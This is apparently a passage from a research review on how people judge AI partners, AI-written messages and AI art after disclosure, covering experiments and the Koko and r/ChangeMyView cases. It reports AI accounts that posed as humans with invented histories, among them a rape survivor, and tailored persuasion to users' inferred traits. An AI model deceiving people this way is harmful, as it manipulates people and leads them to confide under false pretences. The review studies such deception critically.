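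A person with no reason for suspicion will call a partner an AI only if the impression is very strong. Suppose the threshold is high enough that this person would wrongly call one human in 1,000 an AI. That figure is invented, but people rarely accuse acquaintances of being machines. The chance of catching a real AI is then Φ(1.9 − 3.1), or about 12 percent. At that rate, two or three people out of 22 would catch it, which is close enough to the one who did. So the same evidence can produce 91 percent success in one task and 12 percent in the other without any hindsight bias.

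Jones and Bergen's Turing tests count against this explanation. Their judges also knew that one of two partners was an AI, but most still chose wrongly in five-minute games, so knowing this is not enough to identify the AI. But Gressel's participants had a week of messages to think back over. They had also been told that the AI was designed to build trust, so anyone who named the warmer partner would usually have been right.

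Hindsight bias may still have played a part, but it concerns what people believe they knew earlier, and picking out the AI doesn't involve any claim about that. People who see a forgotten name in a new light after learning that one partner was an AI are using new information sensibly. It becomes a bias when they then say they had suspected it all along. Researchers could test for this by recording participants' suspicions during the week and later asking them to recall what they had thought, although asking regularly would probably create suspicion. A less intrusive test would give the chats to new readers and tell them that one partner was an AI. If the new readers identified it about as well as the participants did, hindsight bias would not be needed to explain the participants' accuracy.

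Which explanation is right affects how people should judge themselves after being fooled. Someone who thinks "I should have known" is judging what they saw as if they had been asked at the time whether their partner was an AI, but nobody had asked them.

### What a label does to closeness

Many more studies tell people at the start what they are talking to. The largest experiment of this kind on closeness is *AI outperforms humans in establishing interpersonal closeness in emotionally engaging interactions*, by Kleinert, Waldschütz and colleagues. In 2024, 492 students at German universities spent about 15 minutes trading answers with a partner to questions from a procedure that psychologists use to make strangers feel close quickly. Participants believed their partner was online at the same time, but the researchers had collected all the partner's answers in advance, either from real students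 or from an AI answering as students it had made up.

Afterwards, participants rated how close they felt to their partner by choosing from pictures of two circles, with more overlap meaning a closer bond. When everyone believed that the partner was human and the questions were emotional, closeness averaged 4.48 for the AI and 3.85 for the real students. In small talk, it averaged 3.82 for the AI and 4.33 for the students, though that difference could have been due to chance.

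Kleinert and colleagues think the AI did better because it revealed more about itself. Its answers contained more words about the self, feelings and relationships, and participants felt closer to partners who used more of these words. But the comparison is narrow. The human answers in the emotional conversations came from six students, who wrote short responses in a laboratory without seeing any replies. Their answers do not represent what friends can do for each other. The AI was Google's PaLM 2, which is far weaker than current models.

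The researchers then varied the label on the emotional conversations. Some participants read that their partner was an AI, though for half of them the answers came from the students. The AI label lowered closeness by about a quarter of a standard deviation and led people to write shorter answers. Closeness still rose by 1.03 points over the conversation under the AI label, compared with 1.21 under the human label.

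The experiment can't show whether finding out late would do equally modest harm, because someone who finds out late has believed the AI's childhood memories, which someone who knew from the start would treat as fiction. If the closeness came from what the AI confided, learning that nobody lived those experiences removes its basis. But affection can outlast the beliefs that produced it, as the participant's "new friend" suggests.

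Kleinert and colleagues could have measured how closeness and trust changed when the deceived participants learned that their partner was an AI, but they report no ratings from after that point. They told these participants by email two weeks after data collection ended, which for the earliest participants was more than three months after the conversation. They had also planned to measure trust with a game played for real money, but they dropped the measure because nearly half of the participants handed over the maximum, which left too little room to see differences.

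Other experiments differ on how much it matters whether people believe their partner is an AI. In *10 Questions to Fall in Love with ChatGPT* (2025), 307 people rated ten AI-written answers in a matchmaking scenario, and believing the source was a human or an AI made no significant difference to closeness. An AI label works partly by making people put less into a conversation, which couldn't happen here because participants only read answers and gave none of their own.

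People may also respond to a label that they don't believe. *Study finds users disclose more to AI chatbots introduced as human* (Dolan, 2025) describes an experiment in which Gabriella Warren-Smith and colleagues had 22 adults talk to two identical chatbots, one introduced as a chatbot and the other as Sam, a human research assistant. Participants wrote more to Sam and found Sam more comforting, although most of them suspected that both were bots. They did not trust Sam significantly more. If an introduction affects even people who doubt it, then the difference between a "human" and an "AI" label partly reflects manners or habit, and not only beliefs about the counterpart. The effect of learning afterwards that a counterpart was an AI may differ from that of a label, because it changes what people believe about the conversation but not how they behaved during it.

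### Feeling heard

Yin, Jia and Wakslak (2024) asked people to describe a complex situation in their lives and sent each of them a reply written by a human or an AI, with a label that was sometimes false. According to the summary of this study in *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans* (Ovsyannikova, Oldemburgo de Mello and Inzlicht, 2025), the AI's replies made people feel more heard than the human ones did, but people felt less heard when they believed a reply came from an AI. With truthful labels the two effects cancelled out, so people felt equally heard by humans and by AI.

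In that experiment, replies from a disclosed AI therefore did as well as replies from a disclosed human. AI replies presented as human did better than both, which gives support services an incentive to hide their use of AI. The AI penalty was the gap between AI replies presented as human and those disclosed as AI. The experiment did not test how people who felt heard by a supposed human would rate the same reply after learning that an AI wrote it.

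The AI label seems to matter less to people reading a message addressed to someone else. In a study by Ovsyannikova and colleagues, 556 people judged replies to other people's experiences. They rated the AI's replies as more compassionate than those of trained crisis-line volunteers, even when they knew which was which.

Most of these studies gave participants no say in who answered them. Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, asked people whether they would rather share a recent emotional experience with an AI or a human stranger. They then randomly assigned each person an AI or a human, told them which it was, and let them chat for five minutes. Among people who preferred an AI, those who got one rated the conversation much higher than those who got a human. People who preferred a human but got an AI were somewhat more satisfied than those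 who got a human, but otherwise rated the conversation about the same. An automated analysis found the AI's replies equally empathetic in both groups, so the AI was not kinder to the people who had preferred it.

Someone who finds out late that they were talking to an AI never chose one, so reports from people who sought one out are a poor guide to how a deceived person would have felt if told at the start. Deceived people also differ in whether they would have wanted an AI. Between 63 and 76 percent of participants in the three experiments said they would rather talk to the AI than to a stranger, mostly because they expected it to judge them less or thought it could support them well enough. For people with that preference, the AI penalty may be zero or even negative, and if they are upset when they find out, they are upset about the concealment. People who wanted a human object both to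 the concealment and to having talked to an AI.

People's preference for a human or an AI partner can also change. After the chat, 70 percent of those who had talked to an AI said they would choose one next time, against 46 percent of those who had talked to a human. The shift appeared even among people who had originally wanted a human. A second study, run with OpenAI over 28 days, found a similar shift when the daily conversations were about personal matters. Everyone in these studies knew when they were talking to an AI. If people had a good conversation with an AI they took for a human, learning the truth might make them more open to AI partners too, or the deception might put them off. Shi and colleagues did not test this.

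### Koko and r/ChangeMyView

Outside the laboratory, two organisations have used AI to write to people who expected to hear from humans, and then discussed it publicly. In both cases, the most useful evidence is what the people involved said at the time.

Koko is a nonprofit peer-support service where users reply to people who write about their troubles. In January 2023 its co-founder, Rob Morris, announced on Twitter that it had supported about 4,000 people with the help of GPT-3, an OpenAI language model. The model drafted messages, and human helpers supervised them. Morris wrote that people rated these messages significantly higher than messages written by humans alone, and that response times fell by half. But Koko soon withdrew the feature. Morris said it stopped working once people learned that a machine had helped write the messages, because simulated empathy felt "weird, empty".

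Many readers took this to mean that Koko had experimented on distressed people without telling them, and were furious. Morris replied that he had worded his announcement badly. He said that Koko had not paired anyone with an AI without their knowledge, that helpers had chosen whether to use the feature, and that users knew about it.

Morris's two statements are hard to reconcile. If recipients knew about the AI when they rated the messages, the high ratings show that people can value AI-assisted support when they are told about the AI upfront, and it is unclear who learned anything later. If they did not know, Koko saw a real effect of learning about the AI, but Morris gave no figures for it. The episode is better described as one founder's impression, which he then partly took back, although people often cite it as proof that comfort disappears once the recipient learns of the AI.

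The members of r/ChangeMyView clearly did not know they were talking to an AI. A University of Zurich team posted more than 1,700 AI-generated comments there over several months, under accounts that looked like ordinary members. Some accounts claimed personal histories relevant to the argument. One posed as a rape survivor, another as a trauma counsellor, and another as a Black man who opposed Black Lives Matter. The team also used AI to guess traits such as each person's age, gender and politics in order to tailor the replies.

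The researchers told the moderators about the study only after finishing it, and the moderators informed members in April 2025. In a statement the moderators shared, the researchers said the study would not have been feasible if they had disclosed the AI, and that they had checked every comment for harm before posting it. They apologised for breaking the forum's rule against undisclosed AI but argued that the subject was important enough to justify it.

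The moderators complained to the university and asked it to block publication. They wrote that people do not come to the forum to discuss their views with AI or to be experimented on. The university at first defended the project's value and called its risks minimal, though its ethics commission gave the lead researcher a formal warning. Reddit's chief legal officer called the experiment morally and legally wrong and said the company would make legal demands. The researchers then decided not to publish.

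The members' anger can't tell us the size of the concealment penalty for AI. A human research assistant who invented a rape to win an argument would have caused outrage too, and an AI that argued politely under a clear label, with the forum's permission, would have caused much less. (Whether anyone whom the comments had persuaded changed back is a separate matter.)

The case does show a risk that short laboratory conversations miss. People may regret what they confided once they learn that the other person was an AI, and an apology can't take it back. On such a forum, people sometimes answer a personal story with one of their own. Anyone who did so in reply to the supposed survivor shared something painful because they thought the other person had been through it too.

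### Was the comfort real?

Suppose someone has a bad week, tells a kind stranger about it online, and feels better. The stranger then turns out to be an AI. Whether the person was really comforted depends partly on what comfort is.

Wenger, Cameron and Inzlicht (2026), in *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher*, describe two views of comfort that turns out to have come from an AI. One is that the comfort was fake. Empathy involves sharing another person's feelings and wanting to relieve their suffering, and sceptics argue that an AI can do neither, so its expressions of empathy are imitations, and possibly deceptive. On this view, a person comforted by an AI's "I've been there too" was comforted by a false statement and didn't receive the care they wanted.

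The other answer is that comforting messages succeed if the recipient feels understood and calmer, whatever produced them. Some evidence supports this. Ovsyannikova and colleagues cite an experiment in which people opened up about their feelings for 25 minutes and benefited equally whether they believed the listener was an AI or a human. Perhaps much of the benefit comes from putting a worry into words, which does not require another person.

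The two answers are partly about different things. The person did feel better that day, and no later discovery can change that. But no friend was thinking about them, even before the discovery. How much the discovery takes away should depend on where the comfort came from. Relief at having put a problem into words could survive, but feeling less lonely because one has made a friend probably could not, since the friend is gone. Gressel's survey included items on loneliness and on feeling positive and connected, so repeating those items after the reveal would have been a simple way to test this.

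Another difficulty for the recipient's view is that people may be glad of something they would have refused. Participants in the experiments by Wenger and colleagues could choose, message by message, whether a human or an AI would console them. They chose humans significantly more often, yet rated the AI's messages higher when they chose those. A service that looked only at the ratings would conclude that it should hide the AI and give everyone the better message. That could wrong its users even if the comfort were real, because many of them had reason to turn down comfort from an AI, and they would have no chance to decide that a worse message from a person was worth more to them.

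The case against trusting the partner is stronger in a scam, because the friendliness serves to set the victim up. The trust would be misplaced even if a human had typed every word. When someone discovers that their confidant was an AI run by criminals, the criminal intent may matter more than the fact that it was an AI.

None of this applies in the same way to people who use companion apps such as Replika or Character.ai, or who take their troubles to ChatGPT, because they already know that they are talking to an AI. They can become attached to it or be disappointed by it, but they can't later discover that it is an AI. A 47-year-old man in *Seeking Emotional and Mental Health Support From Generative AI* said that he "felt cared for and listened to" even though he was not talking to a human. He knew this at the time, so his feeling did not depend on mistaking ChatGPT for a person.

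Knowing that a partner is an AI does not make everyone comfortable with it. In *User Perceptions of a Large Language Model–Based Chatbot for Cognitive Reappraisal*, people tried a chatbot for coping with stress. One found its message kind despite knowing that it was automated, while another complained that "the whole mimicking empathy is annoying". People who react the second way can close the app after a minute. If they had instead spent a week with a partner they believed to be human, they would have confided in it before learning that it was an AI.

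## How do people revise their view of messages and creative works made with AI?

A letter, report or poem written with an AI's help usually still has a human author who put their name to it, whereas a chat partner that turns out to be an AI may leave no person to judge. Readers who later learn of the AI's help revise their view of the author. They mostly wonder whether the author did less work than they had supposed, knew less about the subject, or didn't mean what the text expressed.

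*Blissful (A)Ignorance* (2025) reports that people form overly positive impressions of others from their written messages, even though many writers now use AI. Most readers therefore start with a good opinion of the writer, which could fall if they learn that AI was used.

### Rating the same author twice

Nakano, Takezawa and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reader Perception Shifts upon Disclosure of AI Authorship*, measured how readers' opinions of an author change when they learn that AI was involved in the writing. They recruited 261 people in Japan for what they described as a survey about the quality of written messages. Each person read four texts from a set of 18, which included a thank-you letter, a political speech, a diary entry, an encyclopedia entry, an academic essay and a passage from a novel. Participants rated each author on 27 statements about trustworthiness, caring,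 competence, likability and their own desire for further contact with the author.

The researchers then told them what percentage of the text AI had generated or edited, from 0 to 100 in steps of ten. They highlighted the sentences they attributed to AI and asked the same 27 questions again. This produced 990 pairs of ratings, five for each combination of text and percentage. OpenAI's GPT-4o had actually written all 18 texts, with minor human corrections, and the researchers had chosen the highlighted sentences at random, so the stated percentage was unrelated to the quality of the writing.

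Ratings fell on all five measures as the stated AI share rose. To estimate by how much, Nakano and colleagues used regression, which here means finding the straight lines that best predict the change in a rating from the AI share, the purpose of the text and the reader's knowledge of AI. On a seven-point scale, every additional ten percentage points of AI lowered trust in the author by about 0.17 points. The author of a factual text lost about 0.8 points if AI had supposedly written half of it, and about 1.6 points if AI had written it all. (These conversions assume that the researchers standardised the AI share before fitting the lines. The paper doesn't say so, but its figures fit together only on that assumption.)

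The purpose of the text also mattered. The table shows the estimated change per question when the stated AI share was 50 percent, for a reader with average knowledge of AI. The personal messages were a thank-you letter, an email to an old friend and a letter to a friend in hospital.

| | Factual text | Personal message |
|---|---|---|
| Trustworthiness | −0.78 | −1.11 |
| Caring | −0.41 | −0.92 |
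| Likability | −0.57 | −1.12 |
| Competence | −0.64 | −0.34 |

Trust, caring and likability fell more for personal messages than for any other kind of text, while competence fell less. Nakano and colleagues write that AI use "boosted" perceived competence in personal messages, but at this AI share competence still fell, only half as much. This may be because readers expect the author of an encyclopedia entry to know the subject, but don't expect expertise from a friend who writes to them in hospital.

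Readers who rated their own AI skills higher were more forgiving. Among those one standard deviation above average, the penalty to the author for each increase in the AI share was roughly a sixth to a quarter smaller, depending on the measure. Because the skill ratings were self-reported, the result may partly reflect enthusiasm for AI rather than knowledge of it.

In 90 of the 990 cases, the researchers told readers that AI had written none of the text. These readers also answered everything twice and were reminded of AI, so they help to show whether those two things alone lower ratings. Apparently they don't, at least for trust in a factual text's author, where the fitted line puts the change close to zero. Some of these readers commented that they now thought more of the author's skill or sincerity. But "0 percent" also reassures readers, which may have offset a drop caused by mentioning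 AI. A further group that heard about AI in general, and nothing about this author, could have separated the two effects.

As in other before-and-after studies, the drops in ratings combine the penalty for using AI with any penalty for concealing it. Some readers may also have guessed that they were supposed to lower their ratings when they saw a high percentage.

### The reasons readers gave

Participants also explained their ratings, and 532 of the 929 usable comments gave negative reasons. The most common was that the author now seemed less credible or expert (144 comments), followed by awkward style (132), lack of effort (103), the feeling that AI was wrong for the occasion (82) and a loss of human touch and sincerity (71). But the most common response overall, in 183 comments, was that the AI use was appropriate, usually because the stated share was small.

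Readers' complaints varied with the type of text. They cited lost credibility in 39 comments on factual texts but only 7 on personal messages, where they mostly objected that using AI was inappropriate for the occasion (29) or that the message had lost its sincerity (22). They cited lack of effort only 10 times for personal messages, compared with 24 times for fiction and poetry.

Lost effort and lost sincerity seem to be separate complaints, and they may depend differently on how much AI was used. Three quarters of the comments about effort concerned texts with a stated AI share of at least 50 percent, as one would expect if readers were estimating how much work the author had done. Even a small share can raise doubts about sincerity. One participant marked down an apology letter's author at a stated share of 10 percent, writing "I can't help but question whether it's truly sincere".

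### Messages as evidence about the sender

Khadpe, Wenzel and colleagues (2025) argue in *Explaining the Reputational Risks of AI-Mediated Communication* that people think so much less of warm messages written with AI help because they treat a message as evidence of its sender's character, and AI weakens that evidence.

To test this, they asked 119 people to imagine that a neighbourhood event had gone badly and that a friend named John had sent them a message about it. In some versions he apologised and in others he blamed them. Half the messages ended with a note that AI had helped to write parts of them. Participants rated from 1 to 9 how likely a warm person would be to communicate in this way (W), and how likely a cold person would be (C). The researchers then calculated

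warmth score = W / (W + C).

A score of 0.5 means that a warm person and a cold person would be equally likely to send the message, so it doesn't help show which John is. The apology scored 0.75 without the note, as though a warm person were three times as likely as a cold one to send it. With the note, it scored 0.50. The blaming message's score rose from 0.39 towards 0.50 with the note, though that change could have been due to chance.

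In a second experiment, 280 people rated John's own warmth on a seven-point scale. The AI note lowered it from 5.59 to 4.76 when he thanked them and from 5.83 to 4.75 when he apologised. When he bragged or blamed them, the note made no significant difference, though his ratings were slightly higher with it. This suggests that participants did not simply dislike anyone who used AI. The note also made him seem less competent, and this effect did not vary significantly with the type of message. Participants mostly supposed that he had used AI because he struggled to find the right words, and few attributed it to laziness or a lack of regard for them.

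These participants learned about the AI as they read the message. If the explanation also holds for people who find out later, the discovery should cancel the good impression that the message made and do no further harm. A woman who liked John before he apologised would go back to liking him as much as she did then. If she liked him less than that, there must be another cause, such as resentment that he had hidden the AI. Researchers could check by asking for ratings before the message, after it and after the discovery. Nakano and colleagues couldn't do this because readers had no earlier opinion of the message writers, who were strangers.

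The explanation also implies that AI should do less damage when the words were never strong evidence of feeling, as in a routine work email. In *The AI penalty and disclosure paradox*, Sahebi, Formosa and Bankins (2026) had 547 people read either a work email or a social media post in which someone called JT argued for remote working. Participants then learned that JT had written it alone, that JT had used AI to refine and present their thoughts, or that AI had written it without JT's help or oversight. They gave ratings only after learning this, so they had no earlier ratings to stick to or adjust.

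Trust in JT averaged 5.53 out of 7 for the email written without AI and 5.38 for the one written with AI help, a difference that could be due to chance. Trust fell to 4.11 when AI had written the whole email. For the social media post, AI help alone lowered trust from 5.59 to 4.80. People may expect a post to be more personal than an email to colleagues, although the two texts also differed in tone.

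Sahebi and colleagues call their findings a "disclosure paradox" because people want others to disclose AI use but rate them lower when they do. Participants rated the importance of disclosure at 5.40 out of 7. When asked how they would view a text if they saw that it was written with AI help, they averaged 4.17, slightly more favourable than the neutral 4. That prediction was about right for the email, where AI help barely lowered JT's ratings, but too favourable for the social media post.

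*Blissful (A)Ignorance* describes a 2023 experiment by Glikson and Asscher in which using AI made an apology less effective. The effect was smaller when the sender had used AI only to translate or correct grammar, and so had still decided what to say.

### Cards, apologies and love letters

People often discover by accident that a personal message was written with AI. For *ChatGPT, help me draft a breakup text*, Wang and Luppi (2026) collected 131 public posts, videos and articles about the use of AI in relationships, including 26 accounts from people whose partners had used it. In one widely read Reddit thread, a wife had learned that her husband used ChatGPT for every card he had given her and every apology he had made over several months.

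Posters objected to different things. The top commenter on the wife's thread said that the lying would be the dealbreaker. Another poster asked why their partner couldn't have put "even a LITTLE soul into the apology", and would presumably have been unhappy even if the partner had admitted to using AI from the start. A third had told a partner about their feelings, received AI-generated replies, and felt "tricked and betrayed". Finding one such message can also cast doubt on all the earlier ones, because the recipient cannot tell which ones the partner wrote.

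People who use AI in this way often say in their defence that the feeling is their own and the AI only helped to express it. Wang and Luppi note that this defence is weaker for apologies and declarations of love, because saying the words is part of the act. A husband who struggles to find words for what he did wrong has to think about it. If he skips that, his wife may be right to think she has received less than an apology, even if he is sorry.

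Not everyone reacts badly. One woman was annoyed that her husband had needed ChatGPT to write to her, but eventually took it as a sign that "he cared". Negative reactions far outnumbered positive ones in Wang and Luppi's collection of posts, but they had searched for terms such as "boyfriend using AI to text me", which would mostly find people with a complaint.

By contrast, most interviewees in *From Content to Strategy* (2026) considered it a sign of effort when someone else asked an AI for advice on how to communicate. One said she almost cried when she learned that her mother had asked an AI how to talk to her. A minority disagreed, and one of them called it "a perfunctory act". The interviewees all used AI for such advice themselves, which gave them a reason to be lenient. Advice also differs from a finished message because it adds to the work of writing to someone instead of replacing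 it.

Even people who use AI for personal messages are often uneasy about it. The artist Olivia Tai has set up a box in several US cities where passersby can confess their AI secrets. ABC News' *Is it OK to have AI text your boyfriend?* (2026) reports that people confessed to using AI for a breakup text and a letter for the 80th birthday of a girlfriend's grandmother. Danielle Hass of Kennesaw State University, who studied such messages using imagined scenarios, told ABC News that previous experience with AI did not affect how guilty people felt. She attributed the guilt to a sense of dishonesty.

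Scott Claessens of the University of Bristol told the same reporter that people want effort from those close to them because it shows investment in the relationship. He noted that people already use birthday cards with printed verses, and thought that AI put others off because it is effortless. But buying a card also takes little effort. Cards also differ from AI messages because anyone who opens one can see that the sender did not write the verse, so nobody gives the sender credit that they later have to withdraw.

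### Stories, pictures and music

Readers mark down creative work for AI involvement, even though lost sincerity might matter less there because a reader usually has no relationship with a novelist. In *The Artificial Intelligence Disclosure Penalty*, published in the *Journal of Experimental Psychology: General*, Manav Raj, Justin Berg and Rob Seamans report 16 experiments with 27,491 participants in total. According to Michigan Ross, the University of Michigan's business school, ratings fell by an average of 6.2 percent when people believed AI was involved.

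In one experiment, 1,342 people each read a poem by ChatGPT. Those who were told this enjoyed the poem less, and thought it less creative and of lower quality, than those who believed a poet had written it. A later experiment used stories that had won a competition between 2018 and 2022, presumably without AI. Readers found them 0.393 points less appealing if they believed an AI had written them, and 0.390 points less appealing if they believed a person had written them using AI.

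The penalty did not reliably shrink when participants first read about AI's emotional abilities, when they judged a story on its objective quality instead of its artistry, or when the researchers gave the AI a name and a face. But the penalty is small, which may explain why *Art-ificial Intelligence* (Raj, Berg and Seamans, March 2023), an early draft by the same team, reported that disclosure made no meaningful difference.

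The loss can be much larger when people are deciding whether to pay for something that doesn't exist yet. In August 2023, the crowdfunding site Kickstarter began requiring creators to explain how their projects used AI. Wang and Liang (2026), in *How to Disclose?*, compared projects that used AI with other projects before and after the change. They estimate that the rule reduced the money raised by AI projects by 39.8 percent and the number of backers by 23.9 percent. If the public was turning against AI projects for other reasons then, the estimate would include that too. In their follow-up experiments, people thought creators were less competent the more those creators relied on AI. Doubts about competence matter more to a backer, who needs the creator to finish the project, than to someone who already has a finished story.

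All of these people knew about the AI before they read the story or paid. Shen, DiPaola and colleagues (2024), in *Empathy Toward Artificial Intelligence Versus Human Experiences and the Role of Transparency*, came closer to asking what happens when people find out afterward. In June 2023 they had 985 people write about an event in their own lives and then read two similar first-person stories, one by a human and one by ChatGPT. Some participants knew which was which. At the end, everyone rated how their empathy would change if the stories turned out to be AI-written, on a scale from 1 (a lot less) to 4 (a lot more).

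Participants who had not known who wrote the stories expected to feel less empathy, with averages of 1.82 and 1.88 in the two groups. Those who had known averaged 2.14 and 2.18, still on the "less" side of the scale. Shen and colleagues suggest that openness about authorship had made them more willing to empathise with AI. Or they may already have felt less empathy for the story they knew was by ChatGPT, which left less room for a further drop.

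We can compare these predictions with the empathy people actually felt in a study by Shen and colleagues. When ChatGPT wrote a story in direct response to the participant's own, empathy averaged 4.30 among people who didn't know ChatGPT had written it and 4.02 among those who did. Disclosure therefore reduced empathy only modestly, leaving it about as high as for the human-written stories. Finding out after reading could reduce empathy more, because the reader has already felt for somebody who turns out not to exist. But people may also overestimate how much their feelings would change, and the researchers did not ask anyone to rate a story again after learning who wrote it.

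Most experiments on art and music can't show how people revise a judgment either. *From perceptual rule transformation to listener attribution judgments* (2026) notes that researchers usually tell people whether a human or an AI made a work before asking them to evaluate it. *Assessing Emotion and Sensitivity of AI Artwork* (2022) mentions some studies that revealed the AI only after people had given their judgments, a procedure it compares to the Turing test. Those studies would have needed to collect a second judgment after the reveal to measure any change.

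Indirect evidence suggests that the people who love an AI picture most have the most to reconsider when they learn its origin. *Beauty Is Human* (2026) reports that when people love a piece of AI art, they tend to think a human made it. Porter and Machery suggest, for poems, that people treat their own enjoyment as a sign of human authorship. If this is also true of pictures, the people who love one most are the least likely to suspect that AI made it.

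People who learn only afterwards that a work was made with AI may also have had an experience they would have missed if they had known from the start. In *Is there a "mind" behind the music?* (2026), listeners heard classical pieces and guessed whether a human or a computer had composed them. The more confident they were that the composer was human, the more likely they were to imagine a story as they listened. This is a correlation, and perhaps pieces that suggest a story sound more human. But if believing the composer is human does encourage listeners to imagine a story, someone who learns afterwards that a computer wrote the music has already imagined one and may go on enjoying it.

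### Bias or a fair inference?

People who think less of a text after learning it was made with AI might be prejudiced against AI. Or they might have valued the text partly as evidence of somebody's effort and experience, and be right to value it less once that evidence is gone.

The clearest sign of bias comes from the comments that Nakano and colleagues collected. One reader thought the AI's passages contained more technical terms while the human had handled the emotional side. Another complained of unnatural expressions in a text that was supposedly 40 percent AI, and a third believed the AI's additions had saved a story from being shallow. But GPT-4o had written every sentence, and the passages highlighted as AI-written were chosen at random, so there was no systematic difference to notice. The readers saw what they expected from an AI, whether good or bad. Some complaints about style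 may have been fair, because AI did write the texts and people may notice more on a second look. But the style was no worse at a stated AI share of 80 percent than at 10 percent.

Other results are hard to explain by prejudice alone. In *Humans versus AI* (2023), people rated 30 AI-made paintings that the researchers had randomly labelled as human or AI work. The AI label lowered ratings of liking by 0.17 standard deviations, beauty by 0.22, profundity by 0.47 and worth by 0.61. A general dislike of AI should have affected all four to a similar degree. The pattern makes more sense if people think a painting's origin has little bearing on how it looks but a lot on whether it expresses anything and what it is worth. Similarly, one participant in the study by Shen and colleagues couldn't regard an AI's story as genuine, but wrote that "as a work of fiction I can immerse myself in it".

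The results for the prizewinning stories don't fit easily with the idea that readers reward effort. Someone who writes a story with AI presumably does more than someone who lets the AI write it all, yet the stories lost equally in both cases. Readers may have assumed that "using an AI model" meant that the AI did nearly everything. When Sahebi and colleagues specified that JT had used AI to refine their own thoughts, JT kept much more of the reader's trust than when the AI had written everything.

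Raj and colleagues found that the penalty largely disappeared when their statistical models controlled for how authentic people thought a text was. This doesn't settle whether perceived authenticity explains the penalty, because someone who dislikes AI would probably rate its writing as inauthentic too. A better test would vary effort and AI use separately. Some readers could be told that the author spent three days revising a story with an AI, and others that the author wrote it alone in ten minutes. Readers should prefer the three-day story if they care mainly about effort, and the ten-minute story if they mainly dislike AI.

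Until someone runs that test, it seems best to judge each change of opinion by what it is about. It is reasonable to doubt an apology on learning that an AI composed it, because the wording is no longer good evidence of remorse, but not to decide that the wording has become clumsier. Even a reasonable doubt can be unfair to the particular author. Tai and Claessens both mention people who share no native language with their partner, and such a person may spend longer on a message with an AI than without one.

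## Do people treat an AI as fairly as a person when bargaining and cooperating?

Most of what we know about what people feel they owe an AI comes from economic games, in which researchers pay participants according to the choices they and their partners make. Anyone who treats an AI more generously than self-interest requires therefore earns less money, whereas a reader loses nothing by thinking less of a poem.

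In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to divide a sum of money. If the other accepts, both get their shares; otherwise, neither gets anything. The offer measures the proposer's fairness (mixed with fear of a refusal), while refusing a low offer shows a willingness to pay to punish unfairness. In the trust game, one player can send money to another, the experimenter multiplies it, and the receiver decides how much to send back. The amount sent measures reliance, and the amount returned measures reciprocity because nothing forces the receiver to return any.

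The repeated prisoner's dilemma measures whether people return cooperation over many rounds. It is harder to interpret. Anwar and Georgalos (2026), in *Playing Against the Machine*, used a version in which both players get 30 points a round if they cooperate and 17 if they both cheat. If only one cheats, the cheat gets 37 and the other gets nothing. After each round there is an 80 percent chance of another. Suppose the partner cooperates until cheated and never again afterwards. The expected totals are then

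- always cooperating: 30 / (1 − 0.8) = 150 points
- always cheating: 37 + 17 × 0.8 / (1 − 0.8) = 105 points.

Even a selfish player who feels no obligation should cooperate with such a partner, so high cooperation with an AI in this game may reflect only self-interest.

### What the label changes

*Behavioural evidence for a transparency–efficiency tradeoff in human–machine cooperation* (Ishowo-Oloko, Bonnefon and colleagues, 2019) reports the experiment mentioned earlier, which varied a partner's true and stated identity independently. In it, 698 people played at least 50 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma, half with another person and half with a learning algorithm called S++.

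People cooperated in 46 percent of rounds when they played with a bot and 41 percent when they played with a human. The difference arose mostly because bots kept cooperation steady over the game, while cooperation between people declined. But believing that the partner was a bot lowered cooperation by about ten percentage points, which eliminated the bots' advantage.

The label made no significant difference in the opening round, but it did in the next two, whatever the partner had done before. Participants seem to have been about as willing to make a friendly first move towards a bot as towards a human, but less willing to return one, which looks more like weak reciprocity than initial distrust. Some of the gap later in the game may be due to the algorithm, which lowers its expectations of partners who cheat and then does less to restore cooperation. The researchers also told 190 other people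 that players do better if they treat the bot as a human, but this made no difference.

Participants in the study by Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues read the label before they started playing, although the paper's statement that cooperation fell "as soon as" the bots' true nature was revealed makes it sound as if they found out during the game.

In *Generative AI Triggers Welfare-Reducing Decisions in Humans* (Dvorak, Stumpf and colleagues, 2024), ChatGPT made decisions on behalf of real participants, who received the winnings. Cheating the S++ bot, by contrast, took money from no one because it didn't play on anyone's behalf. The 2,905 participants played five games: the ultimatum game, a trust game, the prisoner's dilemma, the stag hunt (where cooperating pays best, but only if both players do it) and a coordination game (where players win by picking the same option).

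Some participants gave two answers in each game, one in case their partner decided and one in case ChatGPT did. Others gave a single answer, knowing that their partner might secretly have left the decision to ChatGPT. The study therefore didn't test hidden use separately from uncertain use, because nobody was led to believe that a human was certainly deciding when ChatGPT was.

People behaved worse towards ChatGPT than towards people in all five games. Dvorak and colleagues combined the decisions into an index, with higher scores for choices that are better for the players overall. The index fell from 0.71 to 0.63 when the partner had chosen to use ChatGPT, and from 0.69 to 0.65 when chance had assigned ChatGPT to the partner. Expected earnings fell by 6 percent on average, ranging from 3 percent in the prisoner's dilemma to 10 percent in the ultimatum game. Adapting ChatGPT's decisions to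 the partner's own stated preferences didn't help.

When people were uncertain, they behaved as well as they did towards a known human, with an index of 0.71. Yet partners in that condition left 42 percent of their decisions to ChatGPT. If people had simply averaged how they treat humans and how they treat ChatGPT, their score would have been about

0.58 × 0.71 + 0.42 × 0.63 = 0.68.

Participants gave their partners the full benefit of the doubt, even though they said they expected others to delegate. Part of the contrast may come from the method, because answering for a human and for ChatGPT side by side invites people to draw a distinction they might not otherwise make.

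Partners seem to have understood the advantage of concealment, since they delegated to ChatGPT slightly more often when it was secret (42 percent of the time, against 38 percent). But the people on the other side made no further decisions after finding out who had used ChatGPT, so the experiment measured the effects of concealment only before discovery.

Dvorak and colleagues also report nearly equal reciprocity scores towards ChatGPT (0.62) and humans (0.63). The score rises both when people insist on a higher minimum offer in the ultimatum game and when they return more money in the trust game. It could therefore stay about the same if people demanded more from ChatGPT but gave less back to it.

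### The 18 percent gap

With only two players, nobody can choose a different partner. *The cost of being seen as AI in group bargaining* (Godazgar, Mutzner and Yasseri, November 2026) used groups of three, in which players could give an AI a smaller share or leave it out. The study covers 2,234 people in the United States.

Each group had up to two minutes to divide 12 points by moving around a grid where each cell stood for one possible division. Any two players, or all three, could agree on a division by staying on the same cell for ten seconds. A point was worth about 25 pence at the start of each round, and its value fell steadily to zero. Groups stayed together for ten rounds, and each participant received a bonus based on one round.

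The screen labeled each opponent "Human" or "AI", but every player was a person. Players saw the labels of the other two but did not know their own, so those labeled "AI" had no initial reason to play differently. In groups with both labels, players labeled "AI" still did worse than those labeled "Human".

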